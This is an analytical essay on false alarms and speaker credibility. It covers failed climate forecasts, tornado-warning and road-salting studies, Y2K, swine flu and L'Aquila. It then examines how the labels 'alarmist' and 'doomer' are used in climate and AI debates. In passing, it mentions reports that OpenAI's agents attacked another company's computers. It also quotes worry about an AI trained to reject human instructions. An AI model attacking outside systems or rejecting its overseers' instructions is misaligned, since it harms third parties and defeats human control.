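Rode and Fischbeck (2019) compiled their *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* from online sources and internet searches. Such searches tend to find predictions people still talk about, and people talk more about confident predictions that failed than about hedged ones. The list also excludes ordinary predictions, such as how much the planet would warm by a certain year. The failure of all 48 predictions is therefore weak evidence of how often climate scientists are wrong. Fischbeck says that the underlying science has many solid results, and that the problem is the leap from a climate event to its consequences for people. For example, seas may rise as forecast without an apocalyptic flood, because people build defences or move.

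Some of the failures are also debatable. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act in time, and when the deadline passed he set a new one. His deadline was for action, so if it passes without a collapse, he may have been wrong, or collapse may now be unavoidable but still decades away. In 2018, campaigners similarly turned a passage in an IPCC report into the slogan that the world had 12 years left to prevent dangerous climate change. Few listeners will distinguish a deadline for action from a predicted date of catastrophe, so the speaker may lose credibility over a prediction he never quite made.

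Rode and Fischbeck collected data on the predictions and the people who made them, but did not measure public trust. The harm to trust is an inference, which Fischbeck supports by comparing the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. The inference is reasonable, but the data can't show whether anyone noticed the failed predictions or whom they blamed.

### What a quiet year proves

A warning can be sound even if nothing happens. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which he gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so he will look wrong after about nine in ten of those warnings. If he gives twenty such warnings about unrelated dangers, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a record of twenty apparent false alarms would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

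A listener can learn something from a false alarm. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the forecaster is calibrated, and thinks that otherwise he exaggerates, so that the dangers he puts at 10% really have a 1% chance of happening.

| Warnings of a 10% danger, none followed by the event | Chance of this record if he is calibrated | Chance of it if he exaggerates | Her trust afterwards (80% before) |
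|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 78% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 71% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 61% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 37% |

If a forecaster gives a modest chance of disaster each year, one quiet year should barely affect a listener's trust in him, but twenty should more than halve it. If he had instead said once that disaster was 90% likely, and it had not come, her trust would have fallen to 29% immediately. With these invented numbers, one confident failed forecast lowers her trust more than twenty modest ones.

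The table assumes that the dangers are independent. Twenty people who warn of the same famine are in effect giving one warning, and if the famine has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that all twenty will look wrong. Many of the predictions on the climate list depend on the same warming and the same human response to it, so the 48 failures amount to far fewer than 48 separate pieces of evidence.

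Listeners can allow for a warning's uncertainty only if they hear the probability. Someone who hears that a disease "could kill millions" and then sees that it did not cannot tell whether the warning meant a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If predictions that omit uncertainty spread furthest, as Rode and Fischbeck found, the public mostly hears the ones that damage credibility most when they fail. This may also help explain why participants in Howe's sea-level experiment trusted scientists more when the scientists gave both a best and a worst case.

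### Credit after a disaster

People usually check forecasts after a disaster, which biases their judgement in favour of forecasters who predicted one. After the financial crisis of 2007, the public paid close attention to the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior skill. The statisticians Sebastian Lerch, Tilmann Gneiting and their co-authors call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In TerraDaily's *Evaluating forecasts of extreme events* (2017), Lerch explains that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, "predicting a disaster every time becomes a worthwhile strategy."

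Suppose a river floods in five years out of a hundred. One forecaster predicts a flood every year. Another predicts a flood in ten of the years and catches four of the five. If a newspaper checks their predictions only after floods, the first forecaster will have been right five times out of five and the second four times out of five. Over the whole century, the first gave 95 false alarms and the second gave six.

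Lerch and his colleagues tested remedies on forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. They recommend that forecasters state a probability for every possible outcome. Others can then score all the forecasts, including those for quiet years, while giving extra weight to how well they predicted extremes. Rode and Fischbeck similarly advise climate scientists to make regular, short-term forecasts of many climate variables, with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how accurate a forecaster is before deciding whether to believe a prediction of catastrophe.

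Rode writes that "Truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure", because nobody would be left to see one succeed. Any list of expired extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, whether the forecasters misjudged the risk or correctly put it at 10%. Most of the predictions in his own collection, however, are of disasters such as famine and ecosystem collapse, which would leave many survivors. The failure of those predictions tells us more, because people would have been able to observe their success.

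People who outlive a predicted extinction date could not have observed any other outcome, and philosophers disagree about whether survival in such cases is evidence against the forecast. In a different debate, John Leslie gave the example of a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed his own death, but Leslie argued that he would still be foolish not to wonder whether they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, a listener who outlives a confident extinction date should trust the forecaster less, roughly as in the example of the 90% warning, and one who outlives a 10% risk should hardly change her mind.

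### Tornado warnings

Weather warnings provide a much better test than climate predictions because forecasters issue many of them and someone checks each one. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Nationally, about 75% of tornado warnings are false alarms, a share known as the false alarm ratio.

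The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. False alarms may have caused the difference, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning or what they thought of the forecasters.

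*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, each surveyed within about a month of the event. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and nearly 40% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

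It is not clear that distrust was the reason. Asked how common false alarms were in their area, 65% of respondents answered 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. After controlling for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Trust in local weather forecasters was slightly lower where the ratio was higher, but the correlation was −0.12, so the ratio accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in trust. People may learn from experience not to respond to warnings without forming any opinion about the forecasters, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people respond. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result and note that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no false-alarm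 effect.

People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. Some 41% described a justified warning that did not come true, 35% described an alarm raised without good cause, and 2% said that there is no such thing. In simple correlations, those who thought of false alarms as justified reported fewer of them. Someone who thinks a warning was justified has little reason to trust the forecaster less, even after many storms miss her house.

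A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), contradicts Trainor's main finding. It surveyed 4,162 people online in the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of the warnings in their counties had been false, but people guessed 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual rates. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. But those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

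The disagreement is probably not due to chance, because the two ranges of estimates do not overlap. By the same rough method, a ten-point rise in the actual false alarm ratio changed the odds of acting by between −3% and +15% in Lim's first two surveys, while Trainor's data imply a fall of between 7% and 28%. The studies covered different regions, and Trainor's respondents were recalling an event only a few weeks old, which should make their answers more reliable. On the other hand, about 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and those are the places where one would most expect people to stop listening.

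Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. Of those asked, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, and 44% said they would be more critical of it, so some evidently said both. They expected to feel much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. These answers are hypothetical, and saying that one would listen sounds more responsible. Still, relief is a natural response to a tornado that doesn't come, and it is missing from the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

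Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, come closest to measuring a credibility cost. In a large regional survey, people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. Comparing the answers with official records showed that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the real record where they lived. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) summarise the result as a chain from more false alarms to more perceived false alarms, less trust and weaker intentions to take protective action. Each link is a correlation, and distrust could instead make people think warnings are less accurate, since someone who dislikes a government agency may remember its mistakes more readily.

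Anecdotes of lost trust are common but often weaker evidence than they seem. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, James Spann, a television meteorologist in Alabama, says he has no doubt that a high false alarm ratio killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham were false. That rate is barely above the national average. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, where the evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident, Becker, says she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds nobody else there. If that was also true the first time, earlier false alarms can't fully explain why people don't evacuate.

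Warning less often would reduce false alarms but miss more tornadoes, and misses also lower trust in the National Weather Service, according to Ripberger and colleagues. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms affect casualties about as much as the time a warning gives people to prepare does.

### Salt on the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%.

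Most of the 354 students in the analysis also received advice from a computerised aid. It recommended salt when the chance of frost reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Aids with lower thresholds gave more false alarms. Compliance in the table compares how often students followed the aid's advice with how often students without advice made the same choices, so 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

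| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | False alarms as a share of its recommendations | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust fell as false alarms became more common. The difference in trust between the top and bottom rows is a little under half a standard deviation, larger than the losses in Ma's vaccine experiment or Feldman and Hart's test of the word "emergency". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry wolf effect in weather decisions, and they considered the effect moderate.

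Students trusted the least cautious aid as much as any other, but its advice did not influence them. LeClerc and Joslyn also compared the 20% and 30% aids among students who saw no probabilities, and found that the drop in false alarms made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Forecasters who issue slightly fewer warnings to protect their reputations may therefore gain nothing.

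Some students also saw the probability of frost each night. They trusted the forecasts more than students who received advice alone (2.74 against 2.49), complied more and made better decisions. A night without frost does not show that a forecast of a 25% chance of frost was wrong.

In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc and Joslyn made the temperature forecasts less accurate for half of the nights. Students who got the inaccurate half first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. This suggests that early failures may reduce trust in a speaker more than later ones, which would be a particular risk for anyone whose first public act is to predict the date of a catastrophe.

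The road-salting game differs from a warning of catastrophe in several ways. The students learned within seconds whether each alarm was false, wasted only pretend money if it was, and were judging a computer with no motives to suspect. The share of false alarms varied only between about a half and two-thirds, whereas somebody who predicts the end of civilisation has no record of successes.

### Famine and the year 2000

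The Carnegie Mellon release also calls the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich a serial failed forecaster. His most famous prediction, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), was that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that no emergency programme could now prevent it. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, the Sahel and other places that decade, but they killed far fewer people. Farmers in Asia had begun to plant new high-yielding wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

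Critics have used Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) of mass famine in the 1970s as a reason to doubt environmental warnings in general. They brought it up again in January 2023, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him about the loss of species. But his fellow scientists continued to honour him. He shared the Crafoord Prize, a major award in ecology, in 1990, and the Royal Society elected him a foreign member in 2012. Both honours recognised his research on ecology and evolution, which was good regardless of his forecasts, so his colleagues may have trusted him on some subjects and not on others, as careful listeners should. Many of the critics also disliked his support for population control, and would probably have distrusted him even if he had not said when the famines would come.

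Crediting better crops with averting the disaster doesn't defend Ehrlich's prediction, because he had said that nothing could avert it. The engineers who warned about the year 2000, by contrast, said that the faults they described could be fixed. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and might read "00" as 1900, which threatened payrolls, power stations and many other systems. By most estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

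When the year 2000 began without disaster, many people decided that the warnings about the Y2K bug had been a hoax or a sales pitch, but the fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Australian economist John Quiggin made a serious argument for scepticism, pointing out that countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also avoided disaster. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

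An ordinary person who woke up to a normal morning could not tell whether the warning had been true, because nothing would happen if it was false or if it was true and people had acted on it. A speaker who expects people to heed him can reduce this problem by saying beforehand what evidence would show that the danger had been real, such as which systems fail when engineers test them with the clock set forward. Ehrlich could not have used this defence, because he had said that disaster was certain whatever anyone did, so he could not claim any credit when it failed to arrive.

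### A mild pandemic and a false reassurance

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, in June 2009. In July the British government told hospitals to plan for a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the country. Fewer than 500 people died there. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the outbreak a false pandemic and accused drug companies of influencing the WHO. In 2010 journalists writing in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that makers of flu drugs had paid some of the WHO's advisers. An independent committee later found no evidence of wrongdoing, though it criticised how the WHO had handled its advisers' possible conflicts of interest.

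Critics who saw the 2009 H1N1 pandemic warnings as a false alarm came to question the motives behind them. Yet the alarm was partly justified. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but in 2012, two years after the argument about exaggeration began, researchers estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65.

France's national health surveys provide one of the few measures of public opinion before and after such an episode. The government ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, but fewer than one person in ten was vaccinated. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to about 38% in 2010, and many of them named the swine flu vaccine in particular. The surveys can't separate the effect of the warning from that of a clumsy vaccination campaign or rumours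 about side effects, but the fall in confidence was larger than any found in the experiments.

Officials who fear being called alarmist may be tempted to say everything is fine. In early 2009 a long series of small tremors worried the people of L'Aquila, in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, was predicting a large earthquake, but one he had reportedly predicted for nearby Sulmona in late March did not happen. The authorities reported him for spreading alarm. On 31 March a panel of experts met in L'Aquila. In a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people might as well have a glass of wine. An earthquake on 6 April killed 309 people.

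The prosecution's case in the trial that followed focused on the experts' reassurances, though TerraDaily, like much of the press, describes the scientists as having been tried for failing to predict an earthquake. Relatives of the dead testified that families in L'Aquila traditionally went outdoors after a strong tremor, and that the experts had persuaded them to stay in bed. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

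Giuliani became a hero to many people in the town, although he had raised a false alarm a few days earlier. Seismologists do not accept that radon can show when and where an earthquake will strike.

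## How the labels "alarmist" and "doomer" are used

Most people who call a speaker alarmist do so before anyone knows whether he is right. The authorities in L'Aquila who reported Giuliani for spreading alarm had some evidence, because the earthquake he predicted had not happened. Critics of climate campaigners have used "alarmist" for decades, and "doomer" is the usual word in the argument over AI. Both words describe the speaker, so a listener can accept either without learning anything about the danger.

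### What the label does in an argument

Calling a speaker alarmist invites the audience to wonder why he talks that way. He may be anxious by nature, or he may want money, votes or attention, and people can discuss this without looking at his evidence. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, reports that the researcher, Coxon, received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. It adds that three well-known campaigners reposted his resignation within 15 minutes, but concedes that none of this "necessarily disproves Coxon's claims".

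Such facts do matter when a listener has to take the speaker's word. Townhall also says that, by most accounts, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, which is a good reason to give less weight to what he reports about that company. But his scholarship has no bearing on evidence a listener can check, such as investigators' reports that OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers.

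The earlier worked example shows how much the label could weaken a warning. A listener who was 80% sure that a speaker was careful, and who thought the danger was 50% likely, became 88% sure of the danger after his warning. If a critic had first lowered her trust in him to 50% by calling him an alarmist, the same warning would have made her only 73% sure, even though the critic had said nothing about the danger.

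Critics also use the label to group careful speakers with careless ones. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, groups Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of mass job losses, with the climate writer Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock. The article's complaint is that climate predictions came with confident dates, which passed. That is a fair reason to doubt the people who set the dates, but a poor one to doubt an AI researcher who never made a climate forecast.

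The word "doomer" also covers very different estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure could still think humanity will probably survive the decade.

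### When the criticism is fair

Some speakers do exaggerate, and critics help listeners by saying so. Readers can test an accusation of alarmism by checking whether the critic names the overstated claim and gives a better estimate. Marcus passed this test because he rejected a specific forecast, extinction by 2030, but not the other risks. Donald Trump failed it in September 2026 when he told a technology conference by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He also said "we have to be careful".

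David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI adviser, passes only half of the test. In a podcast in May 2025, he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of choosing the most sensational version of legitimate concerns. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes Sacks as saying that worries about superintelligence and job losses were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He named one claim, that "something like 50% of white collar jobs" would go, but Amodei had made a much smaller one. He had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the quoted remarks, Sacks gives no estimate of his own and goes on to ask what Anthropic's agenda is.

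Requiring critics to offer a better estimate can be too strict. A critic may be able to show that a figure of 10% has no basis without knowing the right figure, but he should then give reasons that a listener can examine. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave such a reason when he objected that arguments for extinction by AI pile one dubious assumption on another. In the same passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he also criticised the communities of the people who make those arguments.

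People who warn about AI can be just as personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, replies to four of Pinker's arguments. One is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander answers that each generation of OpenAI's models has beaten the last at almost everything, and that Pinker has doubted such progress since 2019. He then calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. A reader can judge the reply about intelligence without deciding whether Pinker has behaved badly.

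The test also requires the warner to have said something definite, because critics can't correct an estimate that the warner hasn't given. According to Gulf News, Coxon has admitted that he needs to get better at explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

Another criticism is that a warning can have harmful effects even if it is true. In April 2026 a man who had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that executives' "doomerism" may be worsening political violence, whether or not their warnings are credible. One attack is little evidence of a trend, but the objection is reasonable, and speakers can meet it by changing their wording without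 retracting their forecasts.

### Accusations of alarmism about climate change

Political scientists have counted how often climate contrarians make the charge. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) collected 255,449 documents published by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs between 1998 and 2020. Thirty volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, sorted sample paragraphs by the claim they made: that the world isn't warming, that humans aren't the cause, that the effects aren't bad, that the proposed solutions won't work, or that climate science and the climate movement are unreliable. The team trained a program on these labels and ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs, of which about 515,000 made a contrarian claim.

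Blogs attacked climate science and the people behind it more than anything else. Think tanks attacked them about as often as they attacked climate policy until 2008, when they began to attack policy more often. Blogs attacked the science and the movement about equally, while think tanks more often attacked the movement, accusing scientists and activists of being alarmist and biased. Challenges to models, data and the scientific consensus still make up about a tenth of think tanks' claims.

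The program probably undercounted attacks on the movement. In a test, it found 61% of the paragraphs that contained such attacks, and 78% of the paragraphs it flagged did contain one. If it did as well on the rest, it counted about four attacks for every five actual ones.

The charge of alarmism became more common around 2005. *Foundations of climate change denial* (Jacques and Dunlap, 2025) describes an earlier study of 224 think-tank documents from 1990 to 1997, which mainly argued that the evidence was weak, that warming would be good for people and that the policies would do more harm than good. In the early 2000s think tanks were still mostly disputing the evidence. Coan and colleagues' counts show a later shift to accusations of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy and corruption, which peaked in 2006 and 2007. A larger peak came in late 2009, when somebody stole and published climate scientists'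 emails shortly before the Copenhagen summit.

One explanation is that contrarians turned to attacking the scientists as the science became harder to dispute. Another is that critics had a much more prominent campaign to complain about after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006 and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC in 2007. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the team recorded what the writers claimed and did not judge whether it was true. A paragraph that correctly pointed out a failed prediction and called the person who made it an alarmist could count the same as a baseless insult.

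Among 14 think tanks, those that received a larger share of their income from ten major conservative donors devoted more of their claims to attacking the science and the movement. The donors may have encouraged these attacks or chosen think tanks that already made them, and 14 is a small sample for drawing either conclusion.

Politicians have relied on the charge much less. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, studied three decades of speeches in the US Congress. Complaints about the cost of climate policy made up more than a third of all contrarian claims, while accusations of alarmism spiked in 2009, when Congress was debating a bill to cap emissions. The researchers estimate that conspiracy theories and personal attacks make up 60% of climate misinformation on Twitter. Members of Congress can vote against a bill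 because it is expensive, so they have less need to discredit anyone. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) describes how researchers adapted the method for Twitter by first separating contrarian tweets from mainstream ones, because the original program had learned only from sources already known to be contrarian.

### What the public thinks of the news

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether news reports generally exaggerate the seriousness of global warming, get it right or underestimate it. The question measures perceived alarmism in the news, not among scientists or campaigners. The share answering "exaggerated" was 31% in 1997, reached 48% in 2010, soon after the theft of the emails, and was still 42% in 2014, according to TheBlaze's *Exaggerated, Correct or Underestimated?* (2014).

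The share of Americans who say the news exaggerates climate change has since fallen back almost to where it started. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that it dropped from 41% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, while a record 44% said the news underestimates the problem. Each of these polls covered about 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. People who find warnings exaggerated can evidently change their minds, though the poll does not show why.

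People's answers depend heavily on their politics. In 2025, 78% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought the news exaggerated, according to Green Queen's *In Trump’s America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat*. In 2026 the Republican figure was still 71%. The Democratic figure could hardly fall further, so much of the overall change probably came from independents. People who have read the same news can therefore disagree about whether it is alarmist, and a speaker accused of alarmism mostly by one party learns little from this about whether he overstated anything.

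The rise between 2005 and 2010 coincided with the think tanks' campaign, but also with a recession, more news about climate change and some failed predictions. The series can't show how much the accusations contributed to the rise.

### Research on alarmism as a source of the charge

Commentators have also used research on dire messages to accuse climate campaigners of alarmism. Headline writers generalized from Feinberg and Willer's small 2011 experiments to claim that apocalyptic warnings are counterproductive. Feldman and Hart found that the phrase "climate emergency" slightly reduced credibility, which Grist took as a sign that it might sound alarmist.

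These experiments measured how readers responded to a message. They could not show whether the message overstated the danger, because readers can find a true statement far-fetched or a false one sensible. A campaigner might reasonably conclude from Feldman and Hart that he should write "climate change" for a general audience, but not that the situation is less serious than he thought.

### Scientists who hold back

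People who expect to be called alarmist may soften what they say. James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, described this in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise sea levels by several metres. Hansen recalled that the scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist seemed more authoritative to others, although nobody yet knew who was right. He also thought that scientists who played down the dangers were more successful at getting research funding. He called this the John Mercer effect.

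Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues generalised the idea in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), arguing that climate scientists are biased towards less alarming predictions, the reverse of what their critics allege. For example, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate for that period had been less than 2. Brysse and colleagues mostly blamed the norms of science, which reward restraint and make dramatic results look suspect. Scientists would follow those norms even if nobody had ever called them alarmist.

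Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as head of the institute, has objected to the thesis, and the record of temperature forecasts supports him. With Zeke Hausfather and others, he compared 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the team adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. In 2022 he and several colleagues warned that some of the newest climate models projected too much warming, so averaging the models would exaggerate the future rise in temperature.

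Scientists seem to have underestimated some effects of warming, such as sea level rise, while forecasting the warming itself fairly well. Hansen's explanation for the underestimates rests on his own impressions of colleagues. Climate researchers do face suspicion over their evidence, methods and policy recommendations, as *Coping with an antagonistic climate* describes, but that does not show how many have lowered an estimate as a result. If many have, people who assume that scientists exaggerate will discount figures that are already cautious.

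### Who says "doomer"

In the 2000s, internet users called people "doomers" if they expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the word also came to describe people who feared that AI would kill everyone. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* says that these people may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but that others with different intentions are exploiting them.

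The word "doomer" is especially common among people who want AI to develop quickly. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance too. The *Washington Examiner* ran *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) under a version of the headline that contrasted the president with "doomers". Her summary accused Democrats of marching "in lockstep" behind the AI companies' leaders. If this continues, Americans may come to judge warnings about AI by party, as they already do with news about the climate.

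People given the label respond in different ways. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that it made him very angry. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he advised readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the risks of AI in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. Others have adopted the word. Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme called *Doom Debates*, included an estimate of company values that he called a "Doomer DCF" (discounted cash flow) in the episode described in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Adopting the word leaves critics with less to reveal, but many listeners take it to mean certainty of disaster.

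After Coxon resigned, critics went from questioning his temperament to alleging a plot. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a technology podcast that titled its episode on the affair "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*, in the French magazine *L'ADN*, sets out Sacks's case. Coxon was an unknown researcher, yet his post drew more than 150 million views within hours. *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about it the same day, and an acquaintance of Sacks claimed to have seen that article online 18 minutes before the post. Nobody can now check this claim because the newspaper has updated the page.

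Even if Sacks is right about the timing, that would show planning but not dishonesty, because people who expose wrongdoing often brief a newspaper beforehand. Coxon's own account matters more. According to Townhall, when an interviewer asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he replied, "Not at all." Proof that this was untrue would be a good reason to doubt his honesty, but not to dismiss the danger.

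### Fear-mongering and regulatory capture

The most serious accusation is that AI companies issue warnings for financial gain. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that should restrain it for its own benefit. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, adds that Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

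Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rebutted the attack and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

The charge is plausible in principle. A $1 million safety test is a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but a heavy burden for one with ten employees, so a large company might gain from rules that it also has to obey. However, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups from them. This weakens the simplest version of the accusation, though a company might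 still hope to gain from the reputation for responsibility that comes with supporting such a law.

Sacks made a more specific criticism in August 2026. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed a body that would test AI models before release, and Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted long delays and said, "China's gonna win if we do this." Timing the approvals would test the prediction of delays. The statement about China is itself a confident forecast of disaster with no probability attached. Sacks has also said that training an AI to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, "seems like a recipe for Frankenstein". He evidently doesn't think AI is safe, even though he accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering.

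Sacks thinks the companies frighten politicians to get rules, but critics on the left suspect they are trying to attract investors. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case in the business magazine *Fortune*. A company could seek both rules and investment, but strict rules would tend to slow the growth that investors are paying for.

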